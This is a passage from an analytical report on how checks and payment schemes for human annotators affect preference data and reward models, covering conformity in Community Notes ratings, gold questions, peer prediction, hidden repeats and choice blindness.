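The drop in the correlation means that a rater's viewpoint had become a weaker predictor of which notes she would call helpful, as we would expect if some people had stopped rating according to their own views. The share of minority raters' activity that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. They didn't rate fewer notes overall, and may have rated more, so they seem to have moved to safer subjects instead of leaving.

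### A model of conformity

Alimohammadi and colleagues describe a rater who wants to report her private view, r, but also wants to stay close to the consensus she expects, m. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her own view. She chooses the report a that minimizes

ρ(a − r)² / 2 + (1 − ρ)(a − m)² / 2

Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ(a − r) + (1 − ρ)(a − m) = 0, and therefore

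a = ρr + (1 − ρ)m

If ρ is 0.6, her private view is 0.2 and she expects a consensus of 0.9, she reports 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. If she then picks the nearest option on the form, she clicks "somewhat helpful" for a note she privately considers closer to unhelpful.

If two raters expect the same consensus, the gap between their reports is ρ times the gap between their views. Suppose 60% of raters privately give a note 0.9 and 40% give it 0.2. The honest average is 0.62. If everyone expects a consensus of 0.9 and ρ is 0.6, the minority reports 0.48, the average rises to 0.732, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 0.7 to 0.42. A developer who saw only the reports would conclude that the note was more helpful and less divisive than the raters thought.

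Under their assumptions, Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that if everyone reports honestly, the platform's estimate of a note's helpfulness approaches the true value as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If raters give some weight to the consensus they expect, the estimate approaches a wrong value for at least one note, so adding raters won't correct the error.

In preference data, conformity would reverse weak preferences first. Suppose annotators use a scale from −3 (B is much better) to 3 (A is much better), expect a consensus of 2, and give their private view a weight ρ of 0.6. Someone whose private view is −1 reports 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, which changes their choice from B to A. Someone whose private view is −3 reports −1 and still chooses B. So a reward model trained on these labels would probably be most wrong about pairs where many people have only a slight preference.

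Alimohammadi and colleagues also assume in their model, perhaps wrongly, that raters give less weight to their own view on more controversial notes because they have more reason to anticipate the outcome. But a rating affects the rater's score only if the note becomes Helpful or Not Helpful, and notes that divide people often reach neither status. A rater may therefore feel free to be honest about a controversial note, or see no point in rating it. The second reaction would be a selection effect rather than a conformity effect, and it would explain why minority raters moved to other topics even if none of them ever misreported a view.

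An experimenter can't calculate ρ from a finished set of ratings, because nobody records the raters' private views, but could estimate it by showing randomly assigned groups different forecasts of the consensus. If one group expects 0.8 and the other 0.3, and their average reports differ by 0.2, then 1 − ρ is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Some raters might treat the forecast as information about the note, though, so the experiment would need two more groups that see the same forecasts but know nobody will score them for agreement.

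### Whether the new rule caused the change

The raters who changed most weren't yet subject to the new requirement, which is the biggest difficulty for the conformity explanation. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022) quotes the platform's December 21 announcement extending the requirement from new contributors to everyone. Until then, people who had joined before September could write notes without earning a Rating Impact of five.

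Alimohammadi and colleagues found that from October 2022 to January 2023, the minority-aligned share fell from 31.4% to 24.8% among users who were active before October, but barely changed among new users, from 50.3% to 49.5%. When the researchers used a later version of the platform's code, the share among early users fell less, from 30.8% to 27.8%.

The researchers take the contrast as a sign that early users adapted to a change in policy, whereas new users had only known the new policy. New users would show no later change if they had conformed from their first rating, but then it is surprising that about half of them were minority-aligned, a larger share than among the early users. Early users may still have cared about the new score, or expected the requirement to apply to them eventually. They were probably also used to some scoring for agreement. The rules for the rater helpfulness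 score treat notes from before and after May 18, 2022 differently, which suggests that the platform was already comparing ratings with outcomes by then.

Any of several other events that autumn could have changed who rated notes, which notes they saw and how they judged them. The company began to admit 1,000 new contributors a week, according to Digital Trends' *More Twitter users to soon see fact check notes on tweets* (2022). In early October, it made notes public for all American users. Elon Musk had bought the company by November 8, the day of the midterm elections, when Poynter (2022) reported on the program. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Praises Improved 'Community Notes' as Community Flags His Fake News* describes a change to an algorithm meant to identify more low-quality notes and restrict people who often wrote them.

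An early user's measured viewpoint can shift even if she rates exactly as before. The model re-estimates each viewpoint every week relative to everyone else's ratings, so her estimate can change when different people join and rate different notes.

Alimohammadi and colleagues mention in a footnote that the platform also relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time. This could explain why more notes became Helpful on every topic. It could also explain part of the gap between topics, because a looser definition helps notes that narrowly missed the old one, and divisive notes are less likely to have come that close.

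The correlation may have fallen from 0.79 to 0.53 for another reason. If an influx of new people and subjects made the viewpoint estimates less precise, their correlation with the ratings would fall even if every rater was honest. After the cutoff, the platform's model fitted the ratings much less well, and its average squared error when predicting the following week rose by 76%. The researchers see this as a further sign of strategic rating. Their significance test shows that the fall in the correlation is unlikely to be random variation, but it can't distinguish between strategic rating and less precise estimates.

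The 7.5-point shift away from controversial notes is harder to dismiss, because the researchers compared minority raters with others in the same weeks, so a change that affected everyone equally would cancel out. An election or a change of owner could still affect the two groups differently. The measure of controversy is also crude. It counts the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial, but not climate change. The main analysis used a method for assigning notes to topics that agreed with each of two language-model methods on only about 11% of notes, though most results were in the same direction with all three methods.

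The December announcement allows a better test. Early contributors could keep writing if they had a Rating Impact of at least five or a Writing Impact of at least one. Among those without any Writing Impact, people with a Rating Impact of four were probably very similar to people with five, but only those with four now had to earn the right to write. If the rule causes conformity, their ratings should have moved towards the consensus more than the ratings of people with five. The public data might contain enough people in both groups for a useful comparison.

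Until someone runs that test, the study makes conformity plausible but doesn't show that the rule caused it. The effect could be weaker for preference annotators because they rarely see how others have judged a pair, so the majority is harder to predict. But it could also be stronger, because they may lose income if they predict wrong, while contributors to Community Notes risk only their influence and a privilege.

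### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by their consistency instead of their agreement with the outcome. Their method first fits the platform's model as usual, then computes each rating's residual, which is the actual rating minus the one the model predicted for that person and that note. A rater's average squared residual measures how unpredictable they are. The method then fits the model again, weighting each rater by one divided by their average squared residual.

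Suppose the model predicts that a rater from the minority will give a popular note 0.3. If her ratings typically differ from the model's predictions by 0.1, her average squared residual is 0.01 and her weight is 100. Another rater usually sides with the majority, but his ratings typically differ from the model's predictions by 0.4, so his average squared residual is 0.16 and his weight is 6.25. She has 16 times his influence, although she disagrees with the consensus far more often.

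The researchers tested the method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024. Its median error in predicting the following week's ratings was 28% smaller than that of the platform's method, but its mean error was only 5.7% smaller. The method therefore mostly improved typical predictions and did little for the worst ones. Better predictions of how people will rate a note also don't prove that the method is better at identifying accurate notes.

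Predictable raters aren't always careful. Someone who clicks "somewhat helpful" on everything has residuals only as large as the differences between notes. If those differences are typically 0.2, her average squared residual is 0.04 and her weight is 25. A careful rater whose ratings typically differ from the predictions by 0.3 gets a weight of 11. Someone who rates purely by political side would also get a high weight, because the model includes viewpoint. The method would penalize a rater who often notices errors that everyone else misses.

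We also don't know how raters would behave if the platform told them about such a rule. The proof that these weights are the most efficient assumes that raters report honestly, and Alimohammadi and colleagues leave open how the rule would change raters' incentives. Raters who knew they gained influence by being predictable might stick to a party line or keep following the consensus, which is often predictable too. The method is therefore safer to use for private analysis than for scores that raters are told about.

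Most preference datasets couldn't support a model that estimates each annotator's viewpoint as well as her consistency. Such a model needs many ratings from each person and several people's ratings of each item, but developers often collect one label per pair. A developer could try it on a shared pool like the one the summarization researchers used, if the pool had enough pairs to estimate both.

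### Choosing a standard for preference labels

The standards differ most on contested pairs. Suppose 70% of pairs are clear and 30% are contested, and two annotators each match the standard on 95% of the clear ones. On contested pairs, the first annotator reports her own view and matches the supervisor half the time, while the second guesses the supervisor's view and matches 80% of the time. They score 81.5% and 90.5% against the supervisor on all pairs. Both score 95% against expert answers on clear pairs alone, so the second annotator gains nothing by guessing.

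For a project that collects opinions, expert answers on clear pairs are therefore the best basis for deciding whom to keep or pay. The developer can still give contested pairs to several annotators to measure how much people disagree, as long as it doesn't score individuals on the result. If an annotator disagrees with everyone else on a clear pair, someone should review that pair, because she may have seen an error that the others missed.

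A project that applies written criteria has more reason to use supervisors, since they can explain and correct a misreading of the guidelines. The developer should have supervisors judge each pair before they see the annotator's choice, and give some pairs to two supervisors. If supervisors agree with each other on only 85% of pairs, the developer shouldn't require annotators to agree with them on 95%. The developer should also have a third person review some pairs on which the annotator and supervisor agreed, because neither will appeal a mistake they both made.

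Supervisors can also grade annotators' reasons instead of their choices. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) discusses the difference between answering for how one decided and answering for the result. On the wedding summaries, a supervisor who prefers A could give full marks to someone who chose B because A invents a doubt about trying on dresses. The supervisor could also mark down someone who chose A without mentioning that error. Annotators would then have less reason to guess which summary the supervisor prefers, though they might learn to write whatever reasons the supervisor likes.

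The timing of the explanation probably matters too. Tetlock and colleagues found that people thought in more complex ways when they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, but preference projects often ask for a reason after the choice. An annotator who notes the main strengths and faults of both answers before choosing has no decision to defend yet. Writing these notes takes longer, so a developer may want to require them only for a sample of pairs, and to announce the requirement before the annotator starts reading.

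## Setting how much work is checked and what is paid

After choosing a standard, a developer has to decide how many labels to check against it and how much pay should depend on the result. Existing practice offers little guidance. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid crowdworkers made decisions with help from AI. The researchers reported both a base payment and a bonus in 47 of these studies, but mostly didn't explain how they had set the base pay.

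### The smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile

Suppose that judging a pair carefully costs an annotator c in time and attention. The developer checks a share q of her labels and pays a bonus B for each check she passes. If she cares only about her average earnings, reading carefully is worth it when

q × (pass rate if careful − pass rate if careless) × B ≥ c

The flat pay for each label doesn't affect this condition, because the annotator gets it whether or not she works honestly. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) use the same condition in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* to find the lowest check rate at which honest work is an annotator's best choice, whatever others do.

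Suppose labeling carefully takes an extra 20 seconds per label, which costs the annotator $0.10 at $18 an hour. On clear pairs, a careful annotator passes 95% of checks and a careless one passes 60%, because shortcuts such as picking the longer answer do better than chance. If the developer checks 5% of labels, the bonus for each passed check has to be at least 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.35) = $5.71 to make care worthwhile. If the developer checks 20%, it has to be at least $1.43.

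| Pass rates, careful and careless | Check rate | Smallest bonus per passed check | Average bonus per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 60% | 5% | $5.71 | $0.27 |
| 95% and 60% | 20% | $1.43 | $0.27 |
| 60% and 50% | 5% | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| 60% and 50% | 20% | $5.00 | $0.60 |

Checking more often doesn't change the average bonus, but each gold question takes time that the annotator could have spent on a new pair. With fewer checks, though, the bonus depends more on luck. Over 100 labels, a careful annotator faces five checks at the lower rate and has about a 23% chance of losing at least a fifth of the available bonus. At the higher rate, she faces 20 checks and the chance is under 2%.

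A penalty for failing works as well as a bonus for passing, since only the difference in pay between passing and failing matters. In principle, a developer could check very rarely and set a very large penalty for failing, but payments in most real applications can't go below zero, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spot Check Equivalence*.

The threat of dismissal also acts as a penalty, even where there is no bonus. If an annotator expects to earn another $3,000 from a project and thinks each failed check raises her chance of removal by 0.2 percentage points, failing a check costs her $6 in expected earnings. Many annotators may therefore already have enough reason to read carefully, and a reason to guess what the checker wants.

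### Why contested pairs cost so much

The last two rows of the table describe a pair like the wedding summaries. The answer key lists A, and 60% of careful annotators choose it, as do 50% of those who pick at random. Care raises the pass rate by only ten percentage points, so a 5% check rate requires a bonus of $20.

Even that assumes a fixed answer key. If the developer instead asks an expert who, like the annotator, is 60% likely to prefer A, a careful annotator will match her only 52% of the time, by the formula in *How Humans Help LLMs*, so the bonus would have to be $100.

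The same payment rewards an annotator for reporting an answer she disagrees with. Suppose she reads both summaries, prefers B, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the key lists A. With a $20 bonus and a 5% check rate, reporting A earns her $0.60 on average and reporting B earns $0.40. She gains 20 cents by misreporting, twice the 10 cents it cost her to read the summaries. If she is sure the key lists A, she gains a dollar. A larger bonus doesn't help, because it raises the rewards for guessing the key and for care in the same proportion.

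Paying bonuses only on clear pairs avoids this. Annotators still have a reason to take care over contested pairs, because they usually have to read both answers to tell which kind of pair they have, and by then they have done most of the work. The incentive fails only where annotators can recognize a contested pair at a glance, for instance because requests for poems are always contested and never used as checks.

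### Two kinds of low effort

So far, annotators have been either careful or careless. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* lets effort vary, using a number θ between 0 and 1. On each pair, the annotator judges properly with probability θ and otherwise answers at random. If a share p of careful people prefer A, she chooses A with probability

θp + (1 − θ) / 2

When θ is 0.5, a 60–40 preference becomes 55–45, as it did when half of the 100 hypothetical annotators clicked without reading. A 99–1 preference becomes 74.5–25.5.

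In the paper's second version, θ multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. With θ at 0.5, a 60–40 preference again becomes about 55–45, but a 99–1 preference falls only to 91–9. The first version fits someone who reads half of the pairs and clicks through the rest, while the second is closer to someone who skims everything and still gets the obvious pairs right.

This difference matters for gold questions, which are mostly obvious pairs. A careful annotator would pass 99% of them, the skimmer 91% and the clicker about 75%, although the skimmer and the clicker do the same damage on the contested pair. A developer who worries about skimming needs gold questions that take some reading to answer.

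### Annotators who aim for the pass mark

Many projects pay an all-or-nothing bonus to annotators who reach a certain score on gold questions. This test should become very reliable with enough questions. If an annotator's effort keeps her expected score a fixed distance above the pass mark, her chance of failing shrinks exponentially as the number of questions, n, grows.

But an annotator who is nearly certain to pass can skip some of the reading at almost no risk. She will keep reducing her effort until the pay she expects to lose by failing more often would outweigh the effort she saves. More questions make her score more precise, so she can aim closer to the pass mark.

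The paper works this out for a simple case, in which each gold question gives a score that varies around θ with a standard deviation of 1. If the bonus is W and the pass mark is τ, a little extra effort raises her expected bonus at the rate

W × √(n / 2π) × e^(−n(θ − τ)² / 2)

A little more effort raises an annotator's chance of passing most when she is aiming right at the pass mark, and the gain falls off quickly on both sides. Suppose the bonus is worth just enough to her to make up for one more unit of effort. With 100 gold questions, she aims 0.17 above the mark and fails 4.8% of the time. With 400, she aims only 0.10 above it and fails 2.1% of the time. If she had kept aiming 0.17 above the mark, the 400 questions would have cut her chance of failing to about 0.04%.

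More generally, the paper proves that the variance of the test outcome (pass or fail) shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Up to constants, that is 0.047 at 100 gold questions and 0.020 at 400, so using four times as many questions cuts the variance by only a little more than half. Annotators who dislike risk want higher pay to make up for this variance. The result also holds if the developer moves the pass mark to keep effort at the level it wants.

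The theory assumes that annotators know the pass mark and their own accuracy exactly. Most don't, and a cautious annotator will leave a wider margin above the pass mark. But an annotator who gets a score every week can learn how little reading is enough to pass.

Paying for each passed check means annotators no longer have a pass mark to aim for. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, the developer's loss from being unable to observe effort directly is then inversely proportional to the number of checks. If annotators are indifferent to risk, the loss disappears with any number of checks. However, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, the developer has less control over the effort annotators choose than with a pass mark, which keeps effort close to a stated standard.

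### Paying annotators to agree with themselves

Expert checks are expensive when people only slightly prefer one answer to another. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that, in three datasets where people often had only weak preferences, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels to distinguish a fully careful annotator from a less careful one. It takes that many even when the share of people who prefer each answer is known. A company whose annotators each produce 1,000 labels a week would have to check hundreds of labels per person every week, so it could just as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

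The paper proposes using hidden repeats instead, which it calls self-consistency monitoring. If δ is the chance that even a careful annotator guesses afresh the second time, the probability that her two labels agree is

1/2 + θ(1 − δ) / 2

If δ is 0.02, a fully careful annotator gives the same answer on 99% of repeated items, and an annotator with a θ of 0.8 does so on about 89%. With a hundred repeated items, the estimate of the second annotator's θ would have a standard error of about 0.06.

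The researchers used that value of δ in their payment simulations, but it may be far too optimistic for some tasks. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same side only 68% of the time. If they were all fully careful, δ would be 0.64, and a hundred repeats would measure a θ of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.27, which is too imprecise for deciding one person's pay.

On contested pairs, repeating items may still be better than checking answers against an expert's. With δ at 0.64, an annotator who goes from answering at random to taking full care agrees with their own earlier answers 18 percentage points more often. On a 60–40 pair, the same change raises agreement with a fixed answer key by 10 points, and agreement with an expert who is also split 60–40 by 2 points.

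However, the formula assumes that careless people answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer is also careless but passes every repeat. If careful people pass 68% of repeats, care lowers the chance of passing by 32 points, so no bonus for passing can make reading worthwhile. A developer can use repeats to estimate how consistent its annotators are, but paying for consistency would encourage them to follow a simple rule.

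### Paying without an answer key

Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers compare with those of others. The simplest form pays a fixed bonus when two people match. It is appealing because every label can count towards the bonus. If careful annotators are right on 95% of clear pairs, they match each other on 90.5% of them, while someone who always picks the longer answer matches them on 59%. A bonus of $0.32 a match would then make care worthwhile if every label were compared with a colleague's. However, the developer has to buy a second label for each pair. The bonus also rises to $5 on pairs that split careful annotators 60–40, because they match each other on only 52% of those.

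Paying annotators for matching a colleague also rewards them for giving whatever answer they expect to be common. The Peer Truth Serum corrects for this by dividing the bonus by how often people have given that answer before. Suppose the longer answer has won 80% of earlier pairs. An annotator prefers the shorter one and thinks there is a 40% chance that a colleague does too. With a flat bonus, she would earn more by reporting the longer answer. If the Peer Truth Serum pays $0.05 for matching on the longer answer and $0.20 for matching on the shorter one, she earns an average of $0.08 by reporting her true preference and $0.03 by reporting the longer answer.

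The rule can also overcorrect and reward a false report. If an annotator prefers the longer answer but thinks 25% of her colleagues prefer the shorter one, she will earn more by reporting the shorter. The theory assumes that people who prefer an answer think it is more popular on this pair than it usually is, which may not be true on contested pairs.

The Bayesian Truth Serum uses people's predictions of others' answers instead of past frequencies. It rewards an answer that someone considers unlikely if another person also gives it.

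*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) compared these rules on Mechanical Turk. Workers counted the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. The researchers told some workers that such images contained 60 devices on average, and told others 34. The table shows how far each group's average count was from the correct one.

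| Bonus | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| For a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| For matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer Truth Serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

After the misleading hint, workers under the Peer Truth Serum did significantly better than those without a bonus. They also did better than workers paid for matching, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Workers under the Bayesian Truth Serum did worst, probably because they didn't understand it. About 29% of them found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other rules. Shaw and colleagues had found a gain from similar wording, so the effect of the wording may depend heavily on the task.

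The Peer Truth Serum result is encouraging but uncertain. The researchers ran the treatments one after another, so the groups may have differed. When they repeated the no-bonus treatment with lower pay, the error after the misleading hint fell from 5.63 to 2.84, which leaves less improvement to attribute to the serum. An average can also be accurate because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Finally, workers earned six cents for matching on a count away from the hinted number but only one cent for matching near it, which may have led them to distrust the hint.

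The rule is also hard to apply to preference data because developers shuffle the two answers, so A and B each win about half the time and the serum pays the same for both. To counteract a habit of choosing longer answers, the developer has to record how often the longer answer wins and set the bonus accordingly, and it would have to do the same for every other habit it wanted to correct. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum*, present a more general version and test it experimentally, but a general rule can't distinguish similarities between annotators that come from reading the answers from those that come from a shared shortcut.

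### Adding trusted checks

Gao and colleagues proved that a payment rule based only on people's reports, without advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed, cannot guarantee that honest work always pays best. For example, graders can see an essay's length at a glance, and if they all grade by length, they will agree perfectly. If such a shortcut takes less effort than honest work, there are always situations in which everyone is better off using it.

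Faltings and colleagues doubted that crowdworkers would coordinate their answers. An earlier experiment had found that they could learn to, but in a repeated game that took little effort. Full-time annotators who work together for months are more like the players of that game than like strangers who do a single phone-counting task. They may not need to talk to coordinate, because answer length is an obvious basis for choosing the same answer.

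One remedy is to have a trusted person check some of the labels and to use peer prediction to set pay for the rest. Gao and colleagues compared this with paying a flat amount for the unchecked labels. They showed that, for every peer prediction rule they examined, the combination needs at least as many trusted checks as flat pay does.

For example, with the bonus of $5.71 and flat pay for unchecked labels, a 5% check rate is enough. The required rate rises if annotators also earn $0.10 for every unchecked label that matches a colleague's. When everyone always picks the longer answer, which is correct on 60% of pairs, an annotator who starts reading will match her colleagues on only 59% of pairs instead of all of them, and lose about four cents on each unchecked label. Making up for that loss as well takes a check rate of 6.9%. A rate of about 5.4% would ensure only that annotators earn more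 when they all work honestly than when they all pick the longer answer.

The simpler method has some practical support. Two of the three researchers had helped run a peer-grading system of this kind in a large class for three years, and reported that it worked well. But their theory accounts only for the number of checks and not the cost of the rewards, which suits grades better than wages. It also assumes that trusted evaluators are right on average, whereas on a contested preference pair a trusted evaluator may just have different taste.

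Xu and colleagues reply that their results refute, or at least qualify, the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They measure a payment rule by its "spot check equivalence", the share of tasks a developer would have to check against the truth to motivate people equally well. In one simulation, 50 workers each did 50 tasks, with five workers on every task. When all of them worked at 60% of full effort, simple matching and the Peer Truth Serum both did better than checking 60% of the tasks. Three other, more elaborate rules did slightly worse than checking half the tasks. Matching can do as well as that many checks because it scores all of a worker's answers, although each comparison is noisier than a check against the truth.

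Gao and colleagues ask how many checks it takes to rule out a shared shortcut. The simulation doesn't address that question, because its workers honestly report whatever they see and choose only how hard to look, so a shared shortcut can't arise. Its tasks also have four possible answers, one of them correct, which makes a match between two workers far more informative than a match on a preference pair with two options.

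A developer who suspects a shortcut is therefore safer with trusted checks and flat pay for the rest. The developer can still use annotators' reports to decide where to check. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) studies rules that base the chance of a check on what someone reported. If annotators seem to favor longer answers, for example, the developer could check 8% of the labels that choose the longer answer and 4% of the others. If the bonus were the same for both, annotators would have twice as many chances to earn it by choosing the longer answer, so the bonus for those labels would have to be half as large.

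## Estimating what checks do to preference data

The reward model receives only the annotators' labels, so a check on annotators can affect it only through those labels. The three cases below use simple numbers to show how differently the same kind of check can change what the model learns.

In the first case, the check makes annotators read the answers. Suppose 80% of careful annotators prefer answer A, but annotators judge carefully on only 70% of pairs and click at random on the rest. A gets 71% of the votes, and the reward gap that fits those votes is 0.90. If the check raises the share of pairs judged carefully to 90%, A gets 77% and the gap becomes 1.21. With full care the gap would be 1.39, so the check restores nearly two-thirds of the reduction caused by carelessness.

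In the second case, annotators conform. All of them are careful and 60% prefer A, but half of those who prefer B report A because they expect most people to choose it. A's share rises to 80%, the reward gap rises from 0.41 to 1.39, and the chance that two annotators agree rises from 52% to 68%. The reward model treats a mild preference as a strong one. These labels look the same as those of careful, honest annotators who split 80–20, so nobody could detect the conformity from the labels alone.

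The larger gap then affects the language model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that in the ideal case, the odds that the model gives A instead of B change by a factor of

e^(Δr / λ)

where Δr is the change in the reward gap and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Conformity added 0.98 to the gap. If λ is 1, the odds of A become 2.7 times as high as they would have been with honest labels, and if λ is 0.5, they become 7.1 times as high. The formula assumes that the reward model fits the pair exactly. A real reward model learns from many pairs at once, so the effect would be large only if conformity favored the same kind of answer again and again, such as the more cautious one.

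In the third case, annotators know which labels the developer will check. They get 90% of those right and 75% of the others. If the checked labels make up 5% of the work, overall accuracy is

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 75% = 75.8%

and not the 90% that the audit reports. On a clear pair, a developer who trusted the audit would expect a reward gap of 2.20, but the labels support a gap of only 1.14. Checking 20% of labels in the same way would raise overall accuracy to just 78%.

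### Comparing clear and contested pairs

A developer can often tell whether a check makes annotators try harder or conform more by looking at how many choose the less popular answer. The table starts with annotators who judge properly on 70% of pairs, then shows two possible effects of a check. In one, the check raises this to 90%. In the other, half of those who would have chosen the less popular answer switch to the popular one.

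| How careful annotators split | Minority share before | After more effort | After conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 : 5 | 18.5% | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| 80 : 20 | 29.0% | 23.0% | 14.5% |
| 60 : 40 | 43.0% | 41.0% | 21.5% |

Effort and conformity have almost the same effect on the clearest pairs. On the contested pairs, effort barely changes the minority share, while conformity halves it. A developer who pooled all the pairs could easily miss this difference. Detecting a fall in the minority share from 43% to 21.5% takes only about 70 independent labels from each period, so even a small team could look for conformity this strong.

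Some pairs that look contested from the first votes are fairly clear. When opinion on a pair really splits 80–20, seven people judging it will split four to three about one time in seven. New votes on such pairs will show less dissent even if nobody has changed how they judge. To avoid mistaking this for conformity, the developer should use the first votes only to choose the pairs, then collect fresh labels shortly before and shortly after the change in checking.

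Dissent can also fall because dissenters leave, so the comparison should include only people who worked in both periods. Other changes made at the same time can also reduce dissent, as the history of Community Notes shows. Introducing the check to half the teams a few weeks before the rest would help separate its effect from that of a new model or batch of prompts.

### Repeating pairs before and after a change

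With hidden repeats, the developer can see directly whether the same people changed their answers. Each annotator judges the same pair before and after the developer announces the check, and the developer counts the switches in each direction. On the 60–40 pair in the table, more effort would move about 6% of annotators from B to A and 4% from A to B. Conformity would move 21.5% from B to A and none from A to B. Some annotators would waver even without a check, but roughly as many would switch in each direction, so a large surplus of switches towards the expected answer still points to conformity.

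Measuring only how often annotators repeat their own choices is less informative. Suppose an annotator is torn over a pair and picks A 60% of the time. Two honest answers from her will match 52% of the time. If she reports A half the times she would have picked B, her answers will match 68% of the time. A developer who saw this rise might think the check had made her more careful.

Real improvements in effort may also be hard to detect. If people are as inconsistent as the ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raising the careful share from 70% to 90% would raise consistency only from about 63% to 66%. Detecting this increase would take about 2,800 repeats in each period, even if all were independent.

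Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session. They estimate that 500 repeats in a project of 10,000 labels would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to judge one annotator's consistency, which seems optimistic for preference pairs. If an annotator's true consistency is 68%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Such estimates are useful when the developer averages them over a team, but each is too imprecise to justify dismissing someone.

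*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses a version of this design, in which annotators rated how similar two responses were. The study repeated some pairs after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, and mixed in pairs of identical responses. In preference work, identical pairs would reveal habits rather than errors, because an annotator who keeps preferring the left response can't be responding to the text.

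### Why the reward model's accuracy may not change

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer that annotators chose. This measure can miss the effects of both effort and conformity, because each can change the size of a majority without changing which answer wins. In the first case above, A's share of the votes rose from 71% to 77%, and in the second it rose from 60% to 80%.

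*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that accuracy can reveal very little. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic, and then trained reward models on the data. Reversing a share s of labels has the same average effect as lowering the careful share by 2s, because half of all random clicks are correct anyway. Reversing 15% is therefore equivalent to the careful share falling from 100% to 70%.

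Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. The average reward gap shrank much faster. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with two billion. These percentages aren't safe limits for other projects, because larger models may be less affected by reversed labels and the original labels already contained errors.

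The weaker signal also made the reward model less useful for choosing answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used reward models to pick the best, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. When half the training labels were reversed, the picks were no better than random, although the reward model scored its picks higher when it had more answers to choose from. Its scores still tended to rise with an answer's length.

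Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Conformity exaggerates the lead of whichever answer people expect to win, so it doesn't reverse close pairs in this way, but the result is still a good reason to examine them separately.

A developer can estimate the effect of a check by training one reward model on labels from before it and another on the same number of labels from after it, then comparing the gaps between the scores each model gives to the two responses in a fixed set of pairs. More effort from annotators should widen the gaps mostly on clear pairs. If the second model gives a gap of 1.39, equivalent to an 80–20 split under the Bradley–Terry model, to pairs on which unaudited annotators split 60–40, it has learned a stronger preference than those annotators showed.

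### Choice blindness

Wu's main experiment suggests that written explanations are less reliable than they might seem for telling a real preference from a reported one. Fifty workers on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained ten of their choices, each on a separate page. On four of those pages, Wu secretly showed the answer the worker had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

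Workers did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One worker had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

| What the explanation referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The worker noticed and objected | 9.0% |
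| The answer the worker had chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer the worker had rejected | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

The 91% figure does not mean that 91% of preferences are arbitrary. The workers saw only one answer on the explanation page, so many may have forgotten which they had picked or assumed the website had made an error. About a third of the explanations described the answer the worker had actually chosen. Nine workers who had not objected to anything later described the swap in a questionnaire, so some noticed it but kept quiet. The swap also came after the choice, so it did not change the recorded label or show how often the same people would choose differently on a second look.

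The experiment does show that a plausible explanation is weak evidence that someone holds the preference she explains. In a fifth of the swaps, workers gave reasons for an answer they had turned down moments earlier. An auditor who read only those explanations would have found nothing wrong. A worker who picked the answer she expected most others to pick could presumably defend it equally well. This is another reason to ask for explanations before the choice, with both answers on the page.

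### Filtering out annotators who disagree

Many developers respond to inconsistent data by removing the people who seem to have caused it. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which other quality checks had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had rated the same 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, had given opinions about their work.

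Each filter ranked people largely by how well their answers matched everyone else's, and removed those at the bottom. On the opinion survey, no filter sorted people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the harm ratings, two of the three filters were more accurate than keeping everyone, but mostly when they removed only the lowest 2–4%. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of people, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine annotators.

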